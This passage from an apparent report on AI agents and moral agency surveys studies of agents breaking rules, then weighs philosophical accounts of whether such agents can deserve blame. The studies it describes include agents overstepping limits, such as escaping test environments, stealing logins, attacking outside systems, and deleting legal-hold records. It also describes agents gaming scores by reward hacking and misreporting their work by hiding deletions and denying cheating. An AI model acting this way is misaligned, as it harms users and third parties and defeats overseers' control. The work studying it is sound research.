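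| Condition | Three open-weights models | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No user, ordinary prompt | 38.9% | 0.0% |
| No user, persistence prompts | 68.8% | 27.1% |
| Silent user | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| Agreeable user | 48.6% | 6.2% |
| Trusting user | 65.3% | 6.2% |
| Questioning user | 41.7% | 2.1% |

The violations were clear, and the rule was in the task's documents in every run. Some agents changed a setting marked as reserved for the release manager. One deleted records under legal hold and replaced them in the index with invented entries.

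Lee and colleagues conclude that violations stay high whenever the user is quiet, and that only a questioning user brings them down. Their figures support this better for the trusting user than for the silent one. In the open-weights models, the questioning user lowered violations by 27.1 percentage points compared with leaving the agent alone, but the silent user, whose replies said only that there had been no response, lowered them by 21.6. About four fifths of the reduction therefore occurred without any questions, so something else about these runs must have helped. They contained regular pauses, and the agent's first change to a file or database was held for approval, though the approval step did not block violations. Being prompted to stop and take stock may account for much of the reduction, regardless of who gives the prompt.

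The questions helped beyond that, especially with the records under legal hold, where the violation rate in the open-weights models was 20.8% with a questioning user and 66.7% with a trusting one. They made no clear difference on the customer list. The results for trusting users matter in practice because users often become more trusting. Lee and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, showing that new users let its agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%.

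The experiment counted finishing a task as a violation, because each task's goal could only be reached by breaking a rule. An agent that tries harder to finish will therefore break more rules almost by definition, unless respect for the rule stops it. This makes the experiment a fair test of whether persistence overrides a rule when an agent cannot both finish the task and follow the rule. It provides no evidence about how persistent agents behave when they can finish without breaking a rule, as they can in most work.

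It is also unclear whether the quality that increased was persistence. An agent that carries on because someone told it six times to keep going may be showing something closer to obedience. It might also take the repeated demand as a sign that the user wants the rule set aside, as a junior employee might with an impatient manager. OpenAI's long-running model needed no such reminders. Lee and colleagues say they do not claim that persistence from prompts and persistence from training are the same thing. Their ordinary prompt also applied some pressure, because the software they used tells every agent to keep working until the task is complete.

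People add such prompts because they work. On a set of difficult optimisation problems with no rule to break, the same prompts raised the share of runs that produced a valid solution from 60.0% to 78.9%. The agents used about two and a half times as many tool calls, and most of the gain came from checking their work. Solution quality stopped improving after the fourth reminder, so further reminders would have brought no benefit to justify the risk. Quality did not fall on these problems when the user questioned the agent, which suggests that an agent can be asked to justify itself without becoming overcautious.

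### Knowing when not to act

A good test of restraint must also penalise unnecessary stopping, since an agent that always stopped would be useless. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task but refuse or ask for clarification on the other, which differs in a single detail that makes acting wrong.

In one case, an agent had to prepare a briefing from a policy document and confirm that the approved version was from 2024. In the variant where the agent should abstain, the file gave the year as 2024 but the official register gave 2025. The agent earned credit only if it raised the conflict before starting the task. It earned none for stopping halfway without explanation, or for writing the briefing and mentioning doubts in it.

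Liu and colleagues' main measure is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both versions right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that ignored the details and acted with probability $p$ would get both versions right with probability $p(1-p)$, which is never more than 25%, so a high score is possible only if the agent can tell the two versions apart.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Liu and colleagues also found that the ability to abstain was largely independent of the ability to solve tasks. This is the most direct evidence that an agent can be competent at a task without showing restraint, because the same agents faced nearly identical situations that required opposite actions. Newer models have since overtaken those tested (the newest from OpenAI was GPT-5.5), so the scores are a poor guide to what agents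 can do at the end of 2026. The independence of the two abilities is more likely to last, since improving at tasks doesn't seem to require improving at abstaining.

Agents often recognised the problem too late. Liu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure. Several leading models cancelled the flight first, then found no suitable seat and told the user that the rebooking had failed. The final message was honest, but the user no longer had a flight. An agent can therefore appear to have stopped safely when it has already done harm.

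Few of these failures would be misconduct in a human assistant. The agent in the flight example acted before checking, but it broke no rule and had no reason to want the user stranded. Liu and colleagues also did nothing to make their agents more persistent. In their tasks, the reasons to abstain included missing information, broken tools, ambiguous requests, conflicting constraints and high stakes. Many of these tasks tested whether an agent noticed that anything was wrong, whereas Lee and colleagues tested whether it would break an explicit rule. To stop safely, an agent must both notice problems and follow rules, and it could do either without the other.

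### Telling agents not to cheat

Evidence since 2025 suggests that AI agents break rules even when the rules are clear. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from an organisation that evaluates AI models, described systems that exploited errors in the scoring program to obtain impossibly high scores. When METR asked about such strategies, the same systems rejected them and showed that they knew users did not want them. Explicit instructions did not necessarily help. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) includes results in which models cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 95% when the prompt asked them to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

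Explicit prohibitions reduced cheating but did not eliminate it in a study by Kouremetis (2026). *Every Model Cheats* gave 22 models 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions. The first did not mention cheating, the second told the models to solve the tasks legitimately, and the third listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Under the first set, 37.1% of apparent successes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. The tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% under the first set to 8.5% under the third. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and stricter wording increased cheating in four. As the instructions tightened, cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the systems that ran the test.

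An agent would behave roughly this way if it weighed a prohibition against success, and gave it more weight when the warning was stronger, instead of treating it as a side constraint. The other 14 models did not pass any task by cheating under the strictest instructions. They may have treated the prohibition as something like a side constraint, but 23 tasks are too few to distinguish that from giving it a lot of weight.

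The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a similar pattern when it examined how five models from OpenAI and Anthropic behaved in its security tests in July 2026. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the task or broke the rules of the test to reach the goal. All five models cheated, at rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report on the findings.

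In one of those runs, a setup mistake made the task impossible to complete normally, and the model kept looking for a solution until it contacted services outside the Institute's systems and set off a security alert. No harm resulted. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating when the Institute asked them. The Institute cautioned that cheating does not show that a model has anything like a human intention to deceive. It thought the behaviour depended heavily on training techniques and not just on how capable the model was.

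### A model trained where cheating paid

Anthropic tested the role of training in an experiment published in August 2026. Its researchers deliberately gave a large model, of the size the company sells under the name Opus, extensive reinforcement learning in 80 environments they knew were hackable. The environments came from Anthropic's real training, where the company normally tries to find and repair such flaws. The researchers wanted to see what a model might become if a developer did not make that effort.

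As expected, the model learned to cheat. It also did things well beyond what the researchers had seen it rewarded for. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its test environment, stole login details and attacked other companies' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, the researchers had told the model that it had access to the real internet and that nothing outside the test was a permitted target. It attacked an outside company's systems anyway, after describing them as real.

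Another simulation contained notes, seemingly from an earlier agent that had considered attacking Hugging Face and decided against it for ethical reasons. The model had the relevant rule in front of it and read the notes, but it checked that the target appeared to be real and went ahead with the attack. In its chain of thought, it repeatedly expressed a wish to satisfy the grader or get a high score.

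When there was no obvious grader, or no misconduct that would earn a high score, the same model appeared aligned, meaning it behaved as its developers wanted. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the task at hand. They thought it would have been very hard to tell from ordinary tests of behaviour that anything was wrong. A model can evidently behave well in conversation and most everyday tasks and still do serious harm to get a high score.

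Before this training, the same model never made an unauthorised attack in the simulations. Since the two versions differ only in this training, the training must have caused the difference in their behaviour. This is much stronger evidence of cause than the rising curve in OpenAI's records, which lacked a comparison like this.

It is less clear which part of the training was responsible. The model received rewards for cheating, but it also received extensive reinforcement learning, which tends to strengthen persistence even when cheating isn't rewarded. Separating the two effects would require comparing the model with an otherwise identical one trained for just as long in environments without the flaws. Anthropic called reward hacking in training a plausible risk factor for the security incidents of 2026, but did not claim to have found the cause of any of them.

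The experiment also cannot establish how other models will behave. The researchers chose the environments because they were hackable, so the model was rewarded for cheating far more often than a developer would knowingly allow. Rewarding cheating less often might have a smaller effect or none. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* notes that research on deliberately misaligned models is hard to validate in general. Biologists who study mice can check their results in humans, but AI researchers do not yet have the dangerous future models they would need for a similar check.

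Results from other training setups are mixed. As its title indicates, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to cheat without becoming dangerous in other ways. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* supports the narrower claim that reinforcement learning encourages cheating. It compared two related models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on identical tasks, and the one shaped by reinforcement learning cheated substantially more. Rates across the 13 models tested ranged from 0% to 13.9%, so reinforcement learning is compatible with very little cheating, and much must depend on what the training rewards.

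### Cheating rates at the end of 2026

In December 2026 several news outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward hacking test covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios use 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each version five times.

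It counts three sorts of behaviour as cheating: tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Such tasks are much closer to the office agent's errand than to an attack on Hugging Face. These are some of the results that Gray Swan and Faisal give:

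| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

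Newer models generally cheat less than older ones from the same developer. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models, at 8.0% to 19.5%, cheated far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But models released at about the same time can still differ widely. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Hydrogen in November 2026, five days before GPT-6.2 Astra, and Hydrogen cheated more than twenty times as often as Astra. Developers must be doing something different to produce such large differences, but the scores don't show what.

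The exact order of the models matters less than the gap between the top and the bottom. For Claude Opus 5.5, the statistical uncertainty ranges from 1.2% to 7.8%, which overlaps with the scores of several models ranked near it. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Comparing these figures with the AI Security Institute's from July would not give a valid rate of improvement, because the Institute used security tasks and its own definition of cheating.

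Low rates on this test are still more reassuring than good behaviour in conversation would be. The model that Anthropic trained to cheat seemed aligned when it had no score to gain, but such a model would probably reveal its misalignment on a test where it could gain by cheating. The best agents now pass up nearly all of these opportunities and are still among the most capable available, so an agent can be very good at finishing tasks without being willing to break rules.

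Even so, an agent that cheated on 0.8% of a million tasks would cheat 8,000 times. How much that matters would depend on the tasks. Gray Swan's average covers ordinary work, while the worst conduct of 2026 came from an internal prototype working without the usual safeguards, for a very long time, on problems that may have had no solution.

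## What a being needs to be a moral agent

A person who broke into another company's systems to find the answers to a test would deserve blame. To say the same of an AI agent, one must first show that it can deserve blame at all, and philosophers disagree about what that takes. The most permissive philosophers consider only how a system behaves. Others require that it can feel, has intentions of its own, or can recognise moral reasons and act on them. A few would set the question aside and ask how people ought to treat such systems.

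### Moral agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, tried to define moral agency without relying on free will or mental states, which nobody can observe directly. They began by noting that every description of a thing includes only some of its features. A mechanic looking at a car attends to the engine, while an insurer attends to its market value and the price of spare parts. They call a selection of observable features like this a level of abstraction, and they hold that whether a thing is an agent depends on the level at which it is described.

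To be an agent at that level, it needs three properties. It must be interactive, meaning that it and its environment act on each other. It must be autonomous, which here means only that it can change its own state without a stimulus from outside. And it must be adaptable, so that experience can change the rules it follows. The argument then runs:

1. Anything that is interactive, autonomous and adaptable at a suitable level of abstraction is an agent at that level.
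2. An agent that can cause moral good or evil is a moral agent.
3. Some artificial systems have all three properties and can cause moral good or evil.
4. So some artificial systems are moral agents.

A household thermostat fails the test for agency. It interacts with the room, but it changes state only when the temperature does, and it never revises its rule. A program that trades shares for a pension fund could pass. It reads prices and moves them with its own orders, rebalances its holdings on its own schedule, and revises its strategy after losses. Since it could also ruin thousands of pensioners, it is a moral agent by this definition. A hospital heating system that learns from patients' data how warm to keep the ward is one too. Most people will feel that the definition is too broad, and the likely mistake is the premise that an agent only has to be able to cause good or evil to be a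 moral agent.

Floridi and Sanders defend that premise by separating accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for an evil if it is the source of that evil. It is responsible, and so deserves praise or blame, only if it also has the right intentional states. Their example is Oedipus, who tried not to kill his father or marry his mother but did both. He was the source of the evil but was not to blame for it. The trading program is likewise accountable but not responsible. Nobody should scold it, but engineers may repair, isolate or delete it.

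Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, rejects the split between accountability and responsibility, arguing that to identify someone as a moral agent is already to treat them as a fair target of praise or blame. This is partly a dispute about a word, and Floridi and Sanders may define "moral agent" as they please. But their definition leaves out whether the agent can fairly be praised or blamed, which is the issue here. Saying that the office agent was accountable, in their sense, for exposing forty salaries adds little to saying that it caused the harm.

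Their theory does better as a way of grading conduct. They propose that people choose some function $f$ of the observable features $o_1, \dots, o_n$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$, and count the agent as morally good as long as

$$f(o_1, \dots, o_n) \le \epsilon$$

For an email filter, $f$ might be the share of messages it misfiles. For the office agent, it might be the number of files it opens without permission, with a tolerance of zero. A company could already use this standard, but an agent can meet it without knowing that it exists, so meeting it is no evidence of moral understanding.

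Whether a machine counts as an agent can also depend on the level at which it is observed. Floridi and Sanders discuss a machine that the computer scientist Donald Michie built in 1961 out of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position in noughts and crosses. Coloured beads in each box stood for the possible moves, and the machine played by drawing a bead at random. After a loss Michie removed the beads it had drawn, and after a win he added more of the same colours, until the machine never lost. Someone who watches many games sees its play change, so at that level the machine is adaptable. It is not an agent at the level of someone who can also see into the boxes, because that observer finds one fixed rule applied to changing contents.

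An AI agent's user sees it learn from a failed attempt and try something else, while its developer sees the model's fixed weights applied to a longer and longer prompt. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) objects, from the designer's side, that an agent following a table it cannot modify is not a moral agent at the level of abstraction where the table is visible. Floridi and Sanders can answer that levels of abstraction are not arbitrary and that some suit a given purpose better than others. But it would be strange if an AI agent could lose its moral agency because someone gained access to its code, since whether a human assistant deserves blame does not depend on how much a neurologist knows about her brain.

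### Whether a moral agent has to feel

Many philosophers think the functional account leaves out experience. Himma's *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* starts from the widely held view that a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and know right from wrong. To know right from wrong, the office agent would need concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", and a grasp of basic principles, for instance that one should not harm people without good reason. It would also have to recognize that such a principle is relevant to a closed folder of salaries, and then apply the principle correctly.

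This list doesn't mention consciousness, but Himma finds it reasonable to think that both capacities presuppose it. He argues that praise and censure make sense only towards beings that can experience states such as pride and shame. That may not be true of all blame. Some blame is meant to make the wrongdoer feel ashamed, and it would be pointless to direct it at a being that feels nothing. But people also blame to put on record that someone wronged the victim, and they blame the dead, who can no longer feel shame.

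Véliz offers a fuller argument by adapting a thought experiment from the philosophy of mind. A zombie, in that literature, is an imaginary creature physically identical to a human being which behaves just as humans do but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and betray its friends like anyone else, without ever feeling guilt, sympathy or joy. We can imagine such a creature doing great good and great harm, as a hurricane does harm. Véliz denies that we can coherently imagine it as a moral agent:

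1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Only a being that values something can act for a moral reason, because the reason has to matter to whoever acts on it.
3. Only a being that can feel values anything.
4. Algorithms do not feel.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

Suppose somebody asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it moved for the reason she gave, since it has never felt pain and has no idea what she is complaining of. Humans imagine what an action would do to someone, flinch at the thought and hold back. Someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour, because they have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like. If Véliz is right, the level in Moor's scheme for systems that can work out ethical problems without being conscious is not separate from the highest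 level.

Véliz admits that nobody can prove algorithms feel nothing, but notes that nobody can prove it of rocks either, and puts the burden of proof on those who think algorithms feel. Some of Véliz's other arguments fit current systems less well. Writing in 2021 about programs that selected job candidates or found customers for dubious colleges, Véliz held that one cannot persuade an algorithm with reasons and can only programme it differently. An agent built on a language model can read a reason in its prompt and change what it does. Véliz also warned that programmers can give a machine only crude substitutes for moral reasons, such as "do not make people cry", which goes wrong when a child needs a vaccination. Language models handle that exception easily, though a reward for finishing tasks is also a crude substitute of this kind. But the moral zombie, which feels nothing, would also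 respond to the reason and vaccinate the child, so neither point counts against the claim that valuing requires feeling.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, attacks that claim directly. Semler, whose doctoral supervisors included Véliz, means by consciousness what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience. (A being could have information available for reasoning and memory without any felt quality, and Semler agrees that a moral agent needs at least this much.) The argument is:

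1. Moral agency requires intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding.
2. A being could have each of these without phenomenal consciousness.
3. So, unless moral agency requires something further that depends on consciousness, a being could be a moral agent without it.

Of the requirements for moral agency, intentional action is the easiest to separate from felt experience. On the usual theory, an act is intentional if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Someone who believes that Switzerland is a country feels nothing in particular while believing it, even though the belief leads her to pack a passport. Wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard need not feel like anything either. Semler concludes from such examples that having beliefs and desires does not require feeling them.

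Pain is a harder case, because it seems that only those who have felt pain can fully possess the concept. Semler replies that no one fully possesses any concept, and that a being that has never felt pain could know everything else about it, including that those in pain want it to stop, how it changes their behaviour, and that causing it is bad. This would be enough to work out what it ought to do. It could then count someone's pain as a reason against an act and decide differently because of it, which is what responsiveness to moral reasons involves. People rely on feelings to do this quickly, but feelings can also mislead them, and people sometimes do the right thing without a feeling that motivates them.

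Semler describes moral understanding using a list of reasoning abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of it, give one in their own words, and reach the right verdict in a similar but not identical case. Semler adds that people constantly understand wrongs they have never suffered. Someone who has never been a refugee can understand why it matters that another person is one, and we know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer even though we have no idea what its suffering is like.

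All the people in these examples are conscious, though, so Véliz could reply that they have felt some pain, and that perhaps this small amount of experience lets them extend their understanding to refugees and octopuses. Semler acknowledges the gap and calls the claim that a being with no experience at all could have moral understanding somewhat speculative. A weaker conclusion is still available, that those who think consciousness is necessary have to explain what a little experience of pain contributes that knowledge about pain does not.

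Véliz offers a partial explanation, that nothing matters to an agent without feeling. Semler replies that a being could want others to be well off without feeling that want. So they disagree about whether an unfelt desire is enough for something to matter. Semler sees no reason to withhold responsibility from a zombie that has injured someone, knows that it did wrong, can explain why, and offers to pay for the treatment. Those who share Véliz's view will think the explanation and the offer are hollow, but it is hard to say what the zombie ought to have done differently. It therefore seems justified to conclude that moral agency may not need consciousness. Showing that it definitely does not would require an argument about beings nobody has yet encountered.

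Without the consciousness requirement, researchers could assess whether the office agent is a moral agent before they have a theory of consciousness. The agent would still need the other capacities to qualify. Semler expects these to be difficult to build and still excludes simple chatbots.

### Whose intention was it?

The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson located the missing ingredient elsewhere. In *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006), she argued roughly as follows:

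1. A moral agent's acts come from its own intendings to act, which arise from its freedom.
2. Computer systems have no such intendings, even if some of their internal states work rather like beliefs and desires.
3. So computer systems are not moral agents.

Johnson called computer systems moral entities rather than morally neutral objects, because people's intentions are present in how these systems behave. A speed camera, for example, photographs fast cars even when nobody is operating it, because some people designed it to and others installed it on a particular road. Johnson thought that a full account of an action with a computer therefore has to include the designer, the system and the user.

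This fits the speed camera better than it fits the AI agents of 2026. When OpenAI's model spent an hour looking for a weakness in a barrier so that it could post its results in public, it was not carrying out anyone's plan to post them there. Johnson could reply that machines often do what nobody intended without forming intentions of their own, as when a lift stops between floors. But the lift's stop can be explained without mentioning a goal, and an hour's search for a way through a barrier is hard to explain that way. If intending is a matter of having a goal and selecting means to it, the model intended to post. That leaves Johnson's requirement that the intention arise from freedom. She knew that some computer systems do not behave deterministically, but she did not think this made them free in the way people are.

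Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, applies a similar thought to language models:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to its actions.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard its actions as its own.
3. These together make up the kind of free will that responsibility requires.
4. Systems built on the transformer, the design behind most language models, have neither.
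5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Intentionality here means being about something. A thermometer that shows 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. When a person thinks there is a dog in the yard, her thought is about the dog for her, whether or not anyone interprets it, and this is what Keshet means by intrinsic. She is mistaken if there is no dog, whereas a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only faulty.

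The title refers to how a model produces text. At each step, it gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score $z_i$, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

It then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. $T$ is the temperature, a setting that people choose. Suppose, for simplicity, that the office agent's next step is a single draw between reporting the closed folder and using the colleague's login, with probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2 they become 75% and 25%, and at 0.5 they become about 99% and 1%. Somebody can therefore make the agent use the login about twenty times as often by raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2, without changing the model. Keshet is surely right that the draw is not a choice, just as a person whose hand slipped at random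 one time in ten would not be choosing.

But the draw is only the last step. The software can also skip it and always take the token with the highest probability, in which case the office agent reports every time. Nobody would say that skipping the draw gives the agent free will. Randomness therefore doesn't settle whether the agent is a chooser. That depends on the process that produced the 90% and the 10%, and Keshet needs to show that this process involves no commitment or understanding.

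The argument here relies on an incomplete description of training. Keshet writes that models learn to predict the next token of human text and that sampling plays no part in training. This is true of the first stage, but an agent that has gone through reinforcement learning has also learned from actions it sampled itself. This weakens Keshet's inference from how the models learn to what they lack. It does not prove that the agent's states mean anything to it, because a person still chose how its actions were scored.

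In an appendix, Keshet answers several objections, including one from functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. For a functionalist, pain is the state that injury causes and that leads to wincing and avoidance, whatever the creature is made of. On this view, a system with the right organisation would have real beliefs and intentions. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not show that a system's states are meaningful for it. That is a good answer to behaviourists, who consider only inputs and outputs, but functionalists also consider what happens between them. Keshet adds that functional organisation without intrinsic meaning is not enough, but the two sides disagree about whether the right organisation already provides such meaning, so the answer fails as it stands. Even if functionalism is correct, someone would still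 have to show that language models have the right internal organisation.

Compatibilists hold that an act can be free even if earlier causes determined it, provided the causes were of the right kind, usually ones that respond to reasons. Keshet does not dispute this, but says that statistical correlations, not reasons, control what the models do. The contrast is doubtful. "Statistical" describes how a process works in detail, and "responsive to reasons" describes how its results vary with the situation, so one process could be both. A neuroscientist could give a statistical description of a judge's brain without showing that the judge ignores the evidence. To find out whether a model responds to reasons, researchers have to look at how its behaviour changes when the reasons change.

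Keshet's remarks on commitment are more persuasive. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, and neither statement binds it. People also contradict themselves, but a person who notices the contradiction is under pressure to give up one of the claims. An AI agent can sometimes do the same within a single run. Between runs it usually has no earlier statements to compare, and OpenAI found that its models lost track of instructions even within long runs. An agent that cannot retain a commitment can hardly be answerable for it. This problem has little to do with sampling, and better memory might fix it, but it is a reason to doubt that many present systems are moral agents.

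### Recognising reasons and acting on them

The compatibilist theory that Keshet has in mind comes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who set it out in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They ask about the mechanism behind an act, meaning the process that actually led to it, such as ordinary deliberation or a seizure. Responsibility does not require that the person could have done otherwise on that occasion. It depends on what the same mechanism would do if the reasons were different:

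1. Someone is morally responsible for an act only if it came from a mechanism that is their own and is moderately responsive to reasons.
2. Such a mechanism must be receptive: it recognises reasons, some of them moral, in a regular and understandable pattern.
3. It must also be reactive: in at least one possible situation with sufficient reason to act differently, it would lead the person to do so for that reason.
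4. So an AI agent is morally responsible for an act only if the process behind the act meets these conditions.

A man who is late for a train parks in a space reserved for disabled drivers. His deliberation is receptive if he would see a disabled driver waiting for the space as a reason to leave it, and an ambulance that needed it as a stronger reason. He would fail this condition if he saw a reason to leave when one driver was waiting but none when two were, because that pattern makes no sense. His deliberation is reactive if he would actually leave in at least one of these situations. If he would leave for the ambulance but not for the waiting driver, he is selfish, and responsible for parking there. He would not be responsible if his car had rolled into the space during a seizure, because no reason would have made any difference.

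Fischer and Ravizza require regular receptivity but only a single case of reactivity, because they claim that a mechanism which can react to one sufficient reason can react to any other. The philosopher Alfred Mele challenged this claim with the example of a man so afraid of going outdoors that he would leave his house only if it were on fire. He misses his daughter's wedding next door, although he recognises the reason to go. He would have acted on a different reason, the fire, yet it seems harsh to hold him responsible for staying at home. Fischer and Ravizza can reply that a fire would set off a different mechanism, since extreme urgency may give a person powers that ordinary deliberation lacks. But then they need a way to tell when one mechanism has replaced another, and it is tempting to draw the line wherever it gives the desired verdict.

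The same difficulty arises with AI agents. The model that Anthropic trained in settings that rewarded cheating went ahead with an attack despite having read ethical reasons against it, yet behaved well when misconduct would bring no reward. The behaviour alone is compatible with two explanations. As with the man in the parking space, a single mechanism may be able to react to moral reasons but have failed to do so this time. Or training may have produced something closer to a compulsion, which takes over whenever a score is available.

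The evidence about receptivity is better, but mixed. Agents clearly respond to some reasons. The strictest instructions in Kouremetis's tests greatly reduced cheating, but they included a warning about failing the task. That warning appeals to the agent's goal, so the drop may have nothing to do with morality. Liu and colleagues found that agents often missed a detail that should have stopped them, but many of those details involved problems like missing information rather than harm to anyone.

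A more direct test would hold the task and the reward fixed and vary only the moral reason. In different versions of the office agent's errand, the closed folder might contain forty people's salaries, their medical records, or only a public price list. If the agent used the login less often when more people stood to be hurt, even with no rule against it and no penalty, this would be evidence of regular receptivity to moral reasons and of some reactivity to them. If the rate depended only on how strict the warning was, the agent would be responding to the warning rather than to the moral reason.

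Even with a good result, the mechanism would still have to be the agent's own. Fischer and Ravizza included this requirement for cases of manipulation, such as a person whose deliberation a neuroscientist has secretly rewired. On their theory, people can make a mechanism their own only if they come to see themselves as the source of their behaviour and as fair targets for other people's resentment and gratitude. An AI agent can easily write that it accepts responsibility for exposing the salaries, but it is much harder to find out whether it sees itself in that way. On this point, Fischer and Ravizza's theory requires something close to Keshet's ability to regard actions as one's own.

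### Asking how to treat the systems

Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe took disagreements like these as a sign that philosophers were asking the wrong question. Their paper *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020) concerns method more than metaphysics:

1. The debate about what moral agency requires has become stuck between those who demand mental states such as consciousness and those who look only at function, partly because they mean different things by the term.
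2. People must decide now how to deal with artificial systems, and this debate gives them little help.
3. So philosophers should ask instead how far such systems ought to take part in the human practices that normally assume participants are moral agents.

These practices include trusting someone with a key, asking them to justify what they did, accepting an apology and imposing a punishment. It may make sense to extend only some of them to an AI agent. Questions from a user seemed to help the agents Lee and colleagues tested follow the rules, so a company has some reason to ask its office agent for justifications, whatever kind of being the agent is.

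*Black Box Deployed* (Brophy, 2025) takes a similar approach. It assumes that language models are not moral agents and proposes ten criteria for deciding whether to trust one with morally important work, including sensitivity to context and openness to correction. The standard is whether the system reliably behaves roughly as a human moral agent would. A transport authority could apply this standard to a self-driving bus without first deciding whether the bus is a moral agent.

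Véliz finds it unsatisfying to stop asking what AI systems really are, because we ask for practical reasons. If an AI agent is not a moral agent, some person has to answer for what it does, and punishing the agent would only be for show. This objection counts against the premise that the old debate gives little practical help, and it is strongest for punishment. Locking up a robot deprives it of nothing unless it values its freedom, so whether to punish it depends on what the robot is like. The objection is weaker for asking for justifications, which can be worthwhile even if the being that answers feels and intends nothing. The practical account can therefore postpone the older questions for some purposes, but it needs answers to them for others.

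Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, also looks to social practices but reaches a stricter conclusion. Fenoglio holds that making a commitment requires having a position among others who can challenge it, impose sanctions and withdraw one's standing, and bearing the consequences when they do. At present, only the humans in an exchange with a model do this. A model's output becomes a reason or a promise only when a person treats it as one, and improving the model's abilities would not change that. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position. If they could, being a moral agent would be more like holding an office than having eyesight, and people would need grounds for granting that status. The capacities described by Semler and by Fischer and Ravizza are the natural candidates.

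Applied to a present-day AI agent such as the office agent, the accounts give these results:

| Account | Test | Verdict on a present-day AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Is it interactive, autonomous and adaptable, and can it cause good or evil? | A moral agent at the user's level of abstraction, accountable for harm but not blameworthy |
| Consciousness | Can it feel, so that anything matters to it? | Not a moral agent, unless it turns out to be conscious |
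| Capacities without consciousness | Does it have intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding? | Possible in principle; no one has shown that it has all four |
| Intention and freedom | Do its acts come from its own intendings, arising from freedom? | A moral entity but not a moral agent, though its goals are no longer just those of its makers |
| Commitment | Do its states mean something to it, and does it regard its acts as its own? | Not a moral agent according to Keshet; poor memory for commitments supports this better than sampling does |
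| Reasons-responsiveness | Does its own decision process recognise moral reasons in a regular pattern, and would it ever act on them? | Undecided; it responds to instructions and warnings, but evidence about moral reasons is thin |
| Practical | Should people include it in a given practice that assumes moral agency? | Depends on the practice: asking it for justifications may be useful, punishing it has no clear point |

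## Agents that have goals but no grasp of moral reasons

There is little evidence so far that AI agents respond to moral reasons. Suppose they do not respond to them at all. They might then be amoral instead of immoral. An immoral agent does what it could have seen to be wrong, while an amoral one has no grasp of right and wrong in the first place. The argument for calling an agent trained for success amoral is:

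1. Only a being that can recognise and respond to moral reasons can deserve blame.
2. A system trained for task success responds only to what bears on success.
3. So its misconduct is a fault in the system, but not a wrong for which it deserves blame.

If this is right, the office agent that used a colleague's login has a defect the company should fix, but the forty employees would be mistaken to resent the agent.

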